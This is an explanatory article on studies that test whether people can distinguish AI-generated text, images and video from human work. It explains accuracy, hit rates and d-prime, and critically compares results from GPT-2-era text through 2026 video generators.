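# Can people tell AI output from human work? The test results as a measure of AI progress

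## What do these tests measure, and how are they scored?

A discrimination test is a study in which people try to tell AI output from human work. Researchers collect test items, some from an AI system and some from people, and ask judges which are which. A test item can be a text, a photograph, a clip of video or speech, or a whole conversation. The researchers know where each item came from, so they can mark every answer right or wrong. The idea goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 that a judge exchange written messages with a person and a machine and try to work out which was the person. Judges in many recent studies do much less. They look at pictures one at a time and click "real" or "AI" for each.

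These tests appeal to people who forecast AI progress. Most AI benchmarks are exams, so somebody has to write the questions and the correct answers. The only answer key a discrimination test needs is a record of who made what, so it also works for portraits and poems, which have no correct answer. It compares AI with people directly, researchers can repeat it for each new model, and the result is a single number that is easy to understand. Das's *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, reported that US adults identified AI-generated images from early versions of Midjourney, a commercial image generator, about 71% of the time. For models released since 2025, the figure was 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

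It's tempting to draw a line through those two points. But the number depends on the human items and the judges as well as on the AI, and a change in any of them can move it. So can the way the researchers put the question. (There is also a floor effect: once people are guessing, accuracy has almost no room left to fall, however good the next model is.)

### Three designs

The most common format shows one item at a time. *As Good as a Coin Toss* (Cooke, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) used it with 1,276 people, who classified images, sound recordings and video clips as authentic or synthetic. To approximate a social media feed, the researchers let participants scroll through the items at their own pace and reminded them to keep to their usual browsing speed. Participants had read an explanation of synthetic media and knew they were looking for it, but the researchers did not tell them how much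 of it to expect or whether their answers were right.

In a forced choice, the judge sees one AI item and one human item together and has to say which is which. Some researchers avoid this format. *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces*, a 2022 study of whether people can spot synthetic portraits, used single images because that is how people encounter them. Someone looking at a suspicious profile photo doesn't have a genuine one beside it for comparison. Cooke and colleagues also criticize forced choice as unrealistic, along with studies in which judges get feedback, have unlimited time or are told the share of AI items.

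The remaining design is live conversation, in which the judge talks or works with a partner and then decides whether the partner was human or AI. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), participants interacted with human and AI teammates and classified each as "AI", "Human" or "Not sure". Live Turing tests also use this design. No two judges see quite the same item, because the partner responds to what the judge says.

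### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy is the share of all judgments that are correct. If half the items are AI-made, guessing gives 50%. Most studies lead with this figure, which reflects both how well judges can tell AI items from human ones and how readily they answer "AI", without separating the two.

To distinguish these, researchers score AI items and human items separately. The hit rate is the share of AI items that judges correctly call AI. The false alarm rate is the share of human items that they wrongly call AI. A judge who answers "AI" every time has a hit rate of 100%, but also a false alarm rate of 100%. That judge has an extreme response bias, which is a tendency to give one answer regardless of the item.

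Real judges also lean toward one answer. In the study by Cooke and colleagues, overall accuracy was 51.2%, but participants were right about 64.6% of the authentic items and only 38.8% of the items with synthetic content. They mostly assumed that items were real, which makes their accuracy depend on the mix of items. With the same habits and the same ability to tell the two kinds apart, they would have scored about 62% on a test with nine authentic items for every synthetic one, and about 41% with the proportions reversed.

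Psychologists usually separate ability from bias using signal detection theory. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out the method for any task with two kinds of stimulus, from hearing tests to jury verdicts. Applied here, the theory assumes that every item gives the judge an impression of how AI-like it is. AI items seem more AI-like on average, but the impressions vary and the two groups overlap. The judge answers "AI" when the impression is stronger than some cut-off. A more suspicious judge sets a lower cut-off, which raises both the hit rate and the false alarm rate.

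Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average AI item and the average human item on this scale of impressions. Zero means that the judge can't tell them apart at all. The formula is:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The z here converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) from the average. If people's heights follow a bell curve, 84% of people are shorter than the height one standard deviation above the average, so z(84%) is 1. Half are shorter than the average, so z(50%) is 0, and z(16%) is −1. The conversion matters because the same change in percentage points can cover different distances along the curve. Going from 89% to 99% is a much bigger step than going from 50% to 60%.

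### Two studies with the same accuracy

Take two invented studies, A and B, each with 100 AI items and 100 human items.

In Study A, judges call 60 of the 100 AI items and 40 of the 100 human items "AI". They are right about 60 items of each kind, so their accuracy is 120 out of 200, or 60%.

In Study B, judges are much more reluctant to answer "AI". They label 30 AI items and 10 human items as AI, so they are right about 30 AI items and 90 human items. This is again 120 out of 200, or 60%.

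Now the sensitivity:

Study A: d′ = z(60%) − z(40%) = 0.25 − (−0.25) = 0.51 (after rounding)

Study B: d′ = z(30%) − z(10%) = −0.52 − (−1.28) = 0.76

So B's judges are noticeably better at telling AI from human work, but they lose the advantage because they tend to answer "human" when unsure. With a cut-off that favoured neither answer, they would have scored about 65%. The two studies tie on accuracy, and comparing only the share of AI items caught, 60% in A and 30% in B, would wrongly suggest that A's judges are better.

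There is a matching measure for the leaning itself, called c, which is the average of the two z values with the sign reversed. Zero is even-handed, and a positive value means a leaning towards "human". Study A comes out at 0 and Study B at 0.90. The figures from Cooke and colleagues give a c of about 0.3 and a d′ of only about 0.1, so their participants really were close to guessing, as well as being trusting. (Those two values are approximate, because the clips with both picture and sound offered four possible answers instead of two.)

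### Why forced choice gives a higher number

A judge who sees both items together doesn't need a cut-off. Whichever item seems more AI-like gets the vote, so a general reluctance to say "AI" can't affect the score. The judge also has two impressions to work with instead of one. The gap between them is d′ on average, but each impression brings its own random variation, and when two independent sources of variation combine, the spread grows by a factor of √2. Working backwards from the score gives:

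d′ = √2 · z(accuracy)

The same relation, which Stanislaw and Todorov give in the opposite direction, predicts how judges from a single-item study would do in a forced choice. For Study A, 0.51 divided by √2 is 0.36, and 64% of the bell curve lies below that point. With the same AI, judges and items, the score would therefore be 60% in the single-item design and 64% in the forced choice. Study B's judges would go from 60% to 70%.

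Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, ran something close to this experiment. They recruited 608 adults online, explained the purpose of the study, and gave each person ten single portraits and ten side-by-side pairs. The results cover the 524 who remained after the researchers removed people who failed attention checks, left answers out or finished too quickly. Each person saw synthetic faces from only one of five generators. The table combines the study's two training groups, which took these tests before any training, and adds the side-by-side score that the theory predicts from the single-image score if judges have no response bias.

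| Generator and year | One image at a time | Side by side | Predicted side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 (2020) | 57% | 62% | 60% |
| StyleGAN3 (2021) | 65% | 67% | 71% |
| GRAM-HD (2023) | 72% | 79% | 79% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | 89% | 95% | 96% |
| GPT-5 image generation (2025) | 78% | 85% | 87% |

The prediction is crude, since it treats a group average as if it came from one judge, but it's never off by more than about four points. The difference between the formats was statistically reliable for four of the generators, at five to seven points, but too small to be reliable for StyleGAN3. Five to seven points is large enough to mislead a forecaster, who could compare a side-by-side result from one year with a single-image result from the next and report a clear fall in accuracy when the technology hadn't changed.

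Forced choice is the cleaner measure of how far AI output still differs from human work. The single-item design is better for studying whether fakes will fool people, because it is closer to how people encounter them. Response bias belongs in that result, since it affects whether people are fooled.

### Where d′ can mislead

The formulas assume that impressions of AI items and of human items follow bell curves with the same spread. Researchers can't check this with a plain "AI or human?" test. Stanislaw and Todorov explain that checking it requires graded answers, such as a rating from "certainly human" to "certainly AI".

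The assumption can easily fail for AI output. Suppose that 22 of Study B's 100 AI items had a glaring flaw, such as a sixth finger, and the other 78 were perfect. Judges who caught all 22 and called a tenth of everything else "AI" would produce almost exactly B's results. The formula would give a d′ of 0.76, which implies 70% correct in a forced choice. The judges would actually get about 61%, because they would spot all of the flawed items and guess right on half of the rest. A d′ from a single pair of rates is still better than accuracy alone, but it isn't a fixed property of the model.

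On a short test, a judge may also catch every AI item. The hit rate is then 100%, and z(100%) is infinite. One fix is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of AI items before calculating the hit rate, and to do the same with false alarms and human items. With ten AI items and ten human ones, the maximum d′ is then about 3.4, so the scores of very good judges cluster near that value.

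Studies often don't report enough to calculate d′. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies published in 2025 and 2026 and found that most gave a single proportion over all judgments, with no results for individual judges. The studies also differed so much in design, judges and outcomes that Ramos did not try to combine them into one estimate.

### What a time series needs

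For results from different years to form a trend, the task has to stay the same, including its design, the kind of human items, the share of AI items, the time allowed, any practice or feedback, and what judges know in advance. In a small study of women chatting by text, included in Ramos's review, accuracy was 85% among those who knew beforehand that their partner might be a chatbot and 52% among those who didn't.

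Even two studies that show items one at a time can produce very different results. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision—language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, reanalysed an earlier experiment by two of them, in which 1,667 volunteers judged portraits one at a time. The AI portraits came from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 as of July 2025. Accuracy was 85%, compared with 46.6% for images of human faces in the older study by Cooke and colleagues. The gap more likely reflects differences between the tests than a sharp decline in image generators' ability to produce faces. The volunteers had four practice portraits with feedback and then judged twenty more, all of the same type, while Cooke's participants went through 96 assorted images at browsing speed. People may also have got better at spotting AI pictures, as Kim and colleagues suggest,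 but these two studies can't show whether they have.

The judges also have to be comparable. In the portrait experiment, accuracy was 88.5% for people in their twenties and 65.9% for people in their sixties, and nearly half the volunteers were in their twenties. If the five age groups had been equal in size, the average would have been about 79% instead of 85%, with the same pictures and the same accuracy within each group. A change in who signs up for online studies could therefore be mistaken for a change in AI.

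Finally, each result needs the release date of the model that made the items, because a paper can appear long after the technology it tests. Guo and colleagues published in October 2026, but their generators date from 2020 to 2025. Their five results would all fall in the same month if plotted by publication date, but they span five years when plotted by generator, and the oldest images are the hardest to spot. Many studies can't be dated this way from a summary alone. Ramos's table of the 30 studies lists the medium, the judges and the sample size, but not the AI model.

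## Can people recognise text written by AI?

By 2020, ordinary readers did little better than guessing when they tried to tell AI text from human text. The only clear drop in their accuracy came between GPT-2 and GPT-3, language models that OpenAI released in 2019 and 2020. In later tests with newer models and other kinds of writing, readers' accuracy has mostly been near 50%, and sometimes below it.

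### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, showed crowdworkers short stories, news articles and recipes, and asked whether a person or a machine had written each one. Readers were right about 58% of the time when the machine text came from GPT-2, and 50% of the time when it came from GPT-3. The task and the pool of readers stayed the same, so the newer model is the most likely cause of the drop. In OpenAI's own tests in 2020, readers were right about 52% of the time on news articles by the largest version of GPT-3.

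Clark and colleagues then tried to teach people to tell human and machine text apart. One group got written advice on what to look for, another practised on examples and saw the answers with explanations, and a third compared human and machine passages side by side. The best result was 55% accuracy, and the improvement wasn't reliable in all three kinds of text. Before training, readers had focused heavily on grammar, spelling and style, which GPT-3 handled well, and many had underestimated what a machine could write.

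In a 2021 study, Köbis and Mossink found that readers couldn't reliably pick out even GPT-2's poems when people had first selected the best ones. Readers did better on poems that nobody had selected.

### Profiles and poems

In *Human Heuristics for AI-Generated Language Are Flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023), 4,600 participants across six experiments judged whether online professional, dating and home-sharing profiles were written by people or by language models that predate ChatGPT. Their accuracy was between 50% and 52%.

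The best-known result for poetry comes from Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*. They asked ChatGPT-3.5 for poems in the style of ten well-known poets, from Chaucer to the contemporary poet Dorothea Lasky, and used the first ones it produced. Each of 1,634 participants read five real poems by one poet and five imitations. Accuracy was 46.6%. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, cites this result as evidence that the difficulty of recognising AI text isn't limited to prose.

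Readers in that study were more likely to call the AI poems human than the real ones, a pattern known as hyperrealism. Porter and Machery think a mistaken inference explains part of it. People who don't read much poetry tended to prefer the AI poems, which were more direct and easier to follow. They also expected AI poems to be worse, so they took liking a poem as a sign that a person had written it. The choice of human poems also matters, because a difficult poem by T. S. Eliot can look like machine-generated nonsense to a first-time reader. The same model might have done less well against simpler human verse.

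### News from six models

Two papers from 2026 cover a wider range of models, though not recent ones. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reported 2,318 judgments of short news fragments. The AI-made fragments came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and three much smaller models, all released between 2022 and 2024. Persona prompts instructed the models to write as particular kinds of people. Most of the readers were European and university-educated, and they didn't know what share of the fragments was AI-made. For each fragment, they used one slider to rate whether a machine or a person had written it and another to rate whether the news was fake or legitimate.

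Average source ratings for all six models fell between 0.44 and 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. Mistral 7B was about as hard to spot as GPT-4o, although it has only about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers learned in training) and can run on a good laptop. If this result holds up, someone doesn't need a leading model to produce short fake news items that most readers won't recognise as AI-written.

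But a rating near the middle doesn't prove much without human writing to compare it with, and about 98% of the fragments were written by AI. If readers saw them in that proportion, only about 46 of the 2,318 judgments were of human text. The difference between the average ratings for AI and human text was not statistically significant, but with so few human fragments, the test could have missed a real difference of several points.

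In August the same researchers published a second analysis in *Interrupting the Chain* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026). It appears to use largely the same data, since both papers point to the same archive and include 2,355 ratings of model-written text, so it shouldn't count as a replication. The average scores were 0.463 for GPT-3.5, 0.498 for GPT-4o, 0.519 for Mistral 7B and 0.545 for Gemma 7B, a small model from Google. Loth and colleagues conclude that the commercial models were somewhat harder to spot. However, the August paper describes a low score as "more human-like", while the April paper described zero as "certainly machine". If the April description is correct, the commercial models were somewhat easier to spot.

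Readers identified 58.6% of the false AI fragments as machine-written, but only 44.6% of the true ones. Loth and colleagues describe the second figure as below chance, but it is a hit rate, so a reader who answered "machine" at random 45% of the time would do just as well. Still, the 14-point gap suggests that readers treated a false or implausible story as a sign of machine writing and so missed more of the accurate AI text.

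Other numbers in the two papers are inconsistent. In April, Loth and colleagues reported 1,054 participants who each judged at least five fragments, which would make more than 5,000 judgments instead of 2,318. In the August paper, overall accuracy on AI content is 58.4%, but accuracy is 47.8% for the faster half of the judgments and 56.4% for the slower half. An overall average can't be higher than both halves, and two equal halves would give about 52%. The papers also differ on whether knowing a lot about fake news helps. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.35 in April (1 would be a perfect match) and below 0.12 in August. Because so few items were written by humans, suspicion alone raises accuracy, so even the higher correlation may not reflect skill. The broad finding that readers did poorly on these models agrees with the earlier studies, but the finer comparisons need a cleaner test.

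### Short stories

Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University tested fiction in *Bot or not* (2026), published in *Judgment and Decision Making*. They separated the question of whether readers like AI stories from whether they recognize them as AI-written.

In the first experiment, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. People had written three of the stories, and ChatGPT had written the other three on similar themes. The researchers told each reader whether the author was a person or an AI, but sometimes what they said was false. Readers rated the AI stories about 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). They also rated stories higher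 when they believed a person had written them.

In two further experiments, 905 adults who knew that AI might be involved read a human story and a ChatGPT story on the same theme, then guessed the source of each. They were right 39% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other. Sears and Weisberg correctly summarize this as no better than chance, but 39% is worse than chance. Reversing every answer in that experiment would have made 61% of them right. If the two experiments were about equal in size, 39% is too far below 50% to be explained by chance variation in the sample of readers. Those readers had probably noticed a difference between the stories and drawn the wrong conclusion from it, perhaps for the same reason as the poetry readers.

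The 39% result isn't a reliable general figure for AI fiction, because it can depend heavily on which stories the researchers picked. The other experiment's result was 52%. The name "ChatGPT" has also covered many models since 2022, so it doesn't show when the result was obtained.

### What readers look for

Most of the cues readers favour don't help them recognise AI text, because they don't appear more often in one kind of text than in the other. Jakesch and colleagues found that people associated first-person pronouns, contractions and talk of family with human writers. But a language model learns from enormous amounts of human writing, so it can produce "I'm a mum of two" as easily as anything else. When Jakesch and colleagues selected AI-written profiles that had the features people associated with human writers, participants judged them human more often than profiles people had actually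 written.

Cues that suggest a machine wrote a text aren't much more reliable. Lancaster University's *Text editions*, which describes a dataset from a game called Bot or Not?, lists polish, repetition, punctuation and formulaic structure among the features that can seem revealing. Human writing can contain all of them, and a user can ask a model to avoid them. Readers in Clark's study disagreed about whether spelling mistakes were evidence of a machine or a person.

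Quality is a particularly bad cue for whether AI wrote a text. Readers who expect AI writing to be clumsy will mistake a good AI story for human work and a weak human story for AI output. The poetry and fiction results fit this, and so does the news study if readers treated accuracy as a kind of quality.

Outside experiments, people sometimes rely on evidence that has little to do with the prose. Dibia examined 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestselling books and found that 4.4% raised the suspicion of AI authorship. In the Generative AI category, 13 of 37 reviews did. Some reviewers used "AI-generated" as little more than an insult for shallow writing. Others pointed to chatbot replies left in the text, or to an author who didn't seem to exist. This second kind of evidence is much stronger, but it depends on a careless publisher and rarely appears in the few paragraphs shown in an experiment.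 Nobody knows how many of the reviewers were right, because the books' true authorship is unknown.

### Readers who do better than chance

Some groups of readers do better than chance. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), a paper on Google DeepMind's website, participants read justifications for moral and non-moral choices and judged whether a person or a language model had produced each one. Their accuracy was consistently above chance but below 75%.

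One possible reason justifications are easier to recognise than profiles or poems is that a chatbot explains a choice in its usual orderly way, while a volunteer in a study quickly writes a sentence or two. Poems and dating profiles have their own conventions, and following them may hide a model's habits. The fact that the human writers were ordinary people can't explain the difference on its own, because ordinary people also wrote the profiles in Jakesch's experiments, where readers performed at chance. To settle the question, researchers would have to test the same readers on several kinds of text from the same model.

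Experience with AI also seems to help. Participants in Sears and Weisberg's experiments who said they knew AI systems well did better. Knowledge of literature did not help, and Weisberg told Il Foglio that people with a literary background were less accurate. The link with AI familiarity is only a correlation based on self-reports, but it fits research cited by Dibia in which people who write with language models every day recognized AI non-fiction with high accuracy.

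Taking longer might help too. In the news study, the slower half of the judgments was almost nine points more accurate. The researchers rightly treat this result as exploratory, since careful readers may differ from hasty ones in other ways.

Text written partly by a person and partly by AI is even harder to recognise. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), all the writers could use a chatbot, and judges were only a few points above chance at telling which writers had been warned about detection software.

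### Has anything changed since 2020?

Arranged by model instead of by publication date, the main results look like this:

| Model and release | Study | Text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Clark and colleagues | Stories, news, recipes | 58% |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Clark and colleagues | Stories, news, recipes | 50%; up to 55% after training |
| Models before ChatGPT | Jakesch and colleagues | Online profiles | 50–52% |
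| ChatGPT-3.5 (2022) | Porter and Machery | Poems | 46.6% |
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, and small models (2022–2024) | Loth and colleagues | News fragments, nearly all AI-made | About 52%, from the speed split |
| ChatGPT (2022 or later) | Sears and Weisberg | Short stories | 39% and 52% |

Only the first two rows come from a direct comparison, and the drop between them is the only one that is easy to attribute to a better model. Scores after GPT-3 show no clear trend. The lower scores for poems and stories could mean that models have become better at seeming human, but they could equally reflect difficult human poems or a particular pair of stories. None of the models in the table with a known date is newer than 2024.

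AI writing has kept changing since 2020, but it has not become steadily more like human writing. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis, 2025) compared 120 essays by four ChatGPT models with 240 essays by people, all on the same exam question. It measured lexical diversity, which includes how many different words a writer uses and how soon they recur. The AI essays differed from the human ones on all six measures. The two newer models, o4-mini and GPT-4.5, differed more than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did, yet ordinary readers showed no sign of getting better at recognizing AI writing over the same period.

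Software can pick up differences that readers miss. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, catches 97% of AI texts while wrongly flagging only 0.01% of human texts in English. Those rates give a d′ of about 5.6, although the formula assumes bell curves, which is doubtful so far into the tails. The paper also reports that leading language models can now do about as well with a simple prompt. Jeffrey Hancock, one of Jakesch's co-authors, told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that one remedy might be to give AI a recognizable "accent", though AI text apparently already has one that most readers miss.

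A human test may still be able to record progress, because nearly all of these results come from short texts. The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence (2025) ran an informal test on his blog that set AI against four published authors, including himself and Robin Hobb. Readers couldn't reliably tell which of the eight stories, each about 350 words long, were written by AI (PC Gamer, *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*). In August 2025, Lawrence was sure that people would easily beat the models of the time at 20,000 words, but he couldn't test this because he couldn't get enough people to read eight novellas or persuade busy authors to write them.

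## Can people recognise AI-generated images and video?

Accuracy varies much more for pictures than for text. In tests of AI images, it ranges from below 50% to about 85%, and the newest generators don't always produce the images that are hardest to recognise. In tests of fully generated video, people mostly score between 55% and 66%, if real and AI clips count equally.

### Faces

The best-known early results concern faces from a generative adversarial network, or GAN. A GAN trains two neural networks against each other. One produces images, and the other is in effect the judge in a very long discrimination test, distinguishing those images from real photographs. Whenever the second network succeeds, the training process adjusts the first to make its images harder to spot.

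Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid (2022) tested whether people could recognise faces generated by StyleGAN2, a 2020 model that Guo and colleagues later included in their comparison. *What you see is not what you get anymore* (Högemann, Betke and Thomas, 2025) reports that the 315 participants were right 48.2% of the time. A second group, who first learned about common flaws in such images, reached 59%.

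Miller and colleagues (2023) then described hyperrealism in faces. Judges called some AI faces human more often than they did real faces, and the effect was strongest for White faces (Kim and Kim, 2026, *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*). As with the AI poems, the judges seem to have noticed a difference and misread it. Miller and colleagues suggest that synthetic faces mislead people because they look more average and familiar than real ones and are less memorable, according to *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*.

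The racial difference may come from the training photographs. If most of them show White people, the network would learn to generate White faces more convincingly. The difference also makes an average score hard to interpret. Judges who got 44% of White faces right and 56% of the others would average 50% on an even mix, the same as if they had guessed.

Participants tested by Cooke and colleagues also found faces the hardest images to classify. Accuracy was 46.6% for faces, 49.9% for food, 51.7% for animals and 54.7% for landscapes. All the synthetic items came from generators available before 2024. Cooke and colleagues suggest that people may overlook small flaws in a face because they take it in as a whole, while they view other objects part by part.

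A simpler explanation is that GANs may have been better at generating faces than cats or beaches. All the synthetic faces in that test came from GANs, while the other synthetic images came from a mixture of GANs and diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for the type of model, but that doesn't rule out GANs being better at faces.

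### Images of everything else

Later tests mostly find that images of people are easier to judge than images of scenery. In Microsoft's online "Real or Not" quiz, more than 12,500 players around the world made about 287,000 judgments and were right 62% of the time (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025, *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*). Players did best on portraits and worst on natural and urban landscapes, the reverse of the order that Cooke and colleagues found. In a small 2023 experiment by Lu and colleagues, which Högemann and colleagues also summarise, accuracy was about 65% for pictures of people and 56.5% for landscapes.

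In April 2025, Högemann and colleagues showed 104 German-speaking adults 50 pictures of landscapes, buildings and interiors, with no people in them. Half were stock photographs and half came from five openly available generators released in 2023 and 2024. Participants didn't know the proportions. They classified 63.7% of the pictures correctly. They identified about 68% of the AI images, but also called 41% of the real photographs AI. The paper's abstract gives 63.7% as the share of AI images identified, but the detailed results show that this figure is accuracy over all 50 pictures.

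The hit rate depended heavily on the generator. Participants flagged 87% of the images from Kolors as AI-generated, but only 29% of those from FLUX.1-dev, a 2024 model from Black Forest Labs. They also flagged 41% of the real photographs, so they judged FLUX.1-dev's images to be real more often than actual photographs. They were nearly as confident about FLUX.1-dev's images as about the rest, and the more confident they were, the less often they were right.

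However, the 29% comes from only five pictures, which the researchers selected. FLUX.1-schnell, a faster version of the same model, had a hit rate of 74%. People tend to agree about which pictures look fake, so more judges don't make up for a small set of pictures. Högemann and colleagues estimate that their 5,200 judgments carried about as much information as 197 independent ones. On that basis, even the overall 63.7% has a margin of error of about seven points.

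Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, made the task hard on purpose. He took captions beginning with "a man" or "a woman" from real web photographs and gave them to Midjourney v7, a 2025 model. He ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic results. He defends this selection by arguing that people who post AI pictures also choose their best ones.

His 165 volunteers were right 54% of the time, which is also Epoch AI's average for recent models. They labelled 52% of the AI pictures and 44% of the real ones as AI, which gives a d′ of about 0.2. Accuracy on individual pictures ranged from 26% to 87%, so some pictures fooled few people even though the set was deliberately difficult.

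### Why did the portrait judges score 85%?

People did much better in the portrait experiment that Kim and colleagues reanalysed. The volunteers, who took part between August 2025 and January 2026, were right about 84.7% of the AI portraits and 85.7% of the real ones. That is a d′ of about 2.1, roughly ten times Pavão's figure. The gap is odd because the AI portraits are about as recent as Pavão's pictures. Kim and Kim created the portraits with ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 in July 2025.

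Extra effort doesn't explain the difference in results. Participants using phones took about three seconds over each AI portrait, while Pavão's participants averaged more than seven seconds per picture. The participants' backgrounds probably don't explain much either. Those in the portrait test were mostly young people who had found it through online communities, but Pavão also recruited through social media, as well as personal contacts. He expected his participants to know more about AI than most people do.

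The choice of pictures is a better explanation. Kim and Kim had each generator write a prompt to recreate a real portrait, then produce an image from that prompt. This gave them one image per generator for each of 70 people, and they don't report choosing among several attempts. Pavão threw away the pictures that looked artificial, which are the ones judges catch most easily.

The narrow format probably helped too. Every AI portrait came from one of two generators, and the practice portraits included one from each, so a participant could learn what ChatGPT's portraits tend to look like and use that twenty times. Many said they had looked for an unusual texture or a painted look. Among participants using phones, those who mentioned texture scored about four points higher, after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and other strategies.

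The generator also made some difference. Participants using phones identified 88% of the Imagen 3 portraits and 80% of the ChatGPT-4o ones as AI-generated. The test didn't include Midjourney, so it's unclear how much of the gap with Pavão's result comes from his curation and how much from a better generator.

Other studies support the high score. Guo and colleagues also recorded high scores for recent generators, and the StyleGAN2 faces were the hardest to spot. In a test by Kamali and colleagues (2025), described by Högemann and colleagues, more than 50,000 participants judged pictures of people with about 75% accuracy. The July 2025 portraits were not trivially easy either, since the AI models that Kim and colleagues tested on them scored from 58% to 93%.

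Old GAN faces are probably harder to recognise because the models that made them were specialised. StyleGAN2's face model learned to produce only cropped portrait photographs, by copying the statistics of thousands of them. ChatGPT can draw almost anything, and its portraits may have a house style that gives them away. But general-purpose generators can also make convincing faces. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave their conclusion as their title, *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*.

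### Face swaps and lip-syncing

Until recently, nearly all research on fake video was about real footage that someone had altered. A face swap, for example, puts one person's face on another's body, and lip-syncing changes the mouth movements to match new words. The background, lighting and most of the movement are real, so the judge has to find a flaw in a small part of the frame. In a fully generated clip, AI creates the whole scene from a written description or a still image, so a mistake can appear anywhere.

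Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025), in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, reviewed 40 studies from 2023 or earlier. Almost all the videos and images were face swaps or lip-syncs. Results varied widely with the quality of the fakes, and the studies scored participants in so many ways that the reviewers decided not to combine the results.

In the best-known of these studies, Groh and colleagues (2022) found that people recognised real videos more accurately than altered ones and leaned towards answering "real". Their scoring depended on confidence as well as correctness. According to Somoray and colleagues, someone who correctly judged a clip fake with 82% confidence earned 0.82 points. A person who is always right but only 70% sure would average 0.70, and so would someone who is always certain but right 70% of the time, if a confident mistake earns nothing. Such an average can't be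 compared directly with the share of correct answers in a newer test.

Cooke and colleagues used 5- to 6-second clips of people talking, with face swaps, lip-syncing and computer-generated heads. Accuracy on silent clips was 50.7%. It was slightly higher when the speaker used a language the participant knew (52%) than when the language was foreign (49.5%). Across the whole study, participants who said they were highly familiar with deepfakes did no better than the rest. The researchers checked that each synthetic clip they took from existing sources had visible signs of AI.

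In *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, crowdworkers made 960 judgments of 96 videos, some authentic and others with altered picture, sound or both. They rarely called a genuine video fake but missed many of the altered ones. Combining ten people's answers made the verdicts more stable but didn't help with fakes that most people had missed.

### Fully generated video

Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) compare fully generated videos with older kinds of deepfake most directly, in *DF26*. They collected silent five-second clips of one person speaking, from seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. Judges caught 52.6% of these clips, compared with 74.5% of the fakes in a collection of face swaps and talking faces and 69.8% in another collection of deepfakes. Accuracy on real videos was similar in all three. The collections differ in more than technique, but the results suggest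 that good generators now fool people more often than the older methods do, even though they have to create the whole scene.

In the paper subtitled *We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore*, judges flagged 52.6% of the fake videos as fake, but only 24% of the real ones. Their d′ was about 0.8, well above the zero that would indicate chance. The paper's summary describes 52.6% as near chance, but that figure is only the hit rate and doesn't account for how rarely the judges flagged real videos.

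In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 87 people 36 silent clips, half of them AI-made, without saying how many were AI. People identified only 43% of the clips that Google's Veo 3 had made from text, but 79% of those that a smaller model, LTX Video, had made from still images. Each method used a different model, so the study can't separate the effect of the method from that of the model. Each method also had only six clips, and designers had picked the best attempts. Sarfraz and colleagues report a bias towards assuming that videos were synthetic, but their overall figures suggest a slight leaning towards "real". Nature scenes were an exception, as people judged about half of the genuine ones to be AI-made.

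In November 2025, Xue, Qian and colleagues ran a larger test, reported in *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026). They showed 973 US adults clips of everyday scenes from OpenAI's Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney, along with real footage of the same subjects. Accuracy was 62.5%, with almost no response bias. Individual scores ranged from 22% to 100%, but each person saw only 18 clips. With so few clips, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11 points. The actual figure was 14, so most of the apparent difference between good and bad judges could be luck.

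The video company Runway tested its own Gen-4.5 model in January 2026. The model generated each clip from the first frame of a real one, and Runway used the first result every time. The 1,043 participants were right 57.1% of the time. They scored 58–65% on clips of people but 45–47% on animals and architecture. Runway's *The Turing Reel* puts more emphasis on the finding that over 90% of participants "could not reliably distinguish" real from generated video.

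That claim depends on a demanding pass mark of 15 correct answers out of 20. A person who could identify 70% of clips in the long run would fail more often than not. If every participant had the same long-run accuracy of 57.1%, about 8% would still pass by luck, close to the actual share of 9.5%. The 90% figure therefore mainly reflects the short test, and the 57.1% accuracy figure is more informative.

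*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, August 2026) reports results for nine video generators. Each was given the opening frame of real footage of events such as wars and disasters and generated a continuation. Twenty reviewers labelled the clips "real", "generated" or "uncertain". They caught 76% of the clips from OmniWeaving, an openly available model, but only 45% from Kling and 41% from Seedance 2.0, both commercial systems. For 633 of the roughly 16,000 generated clips, all five reviewers who saw the clip labelled it real.

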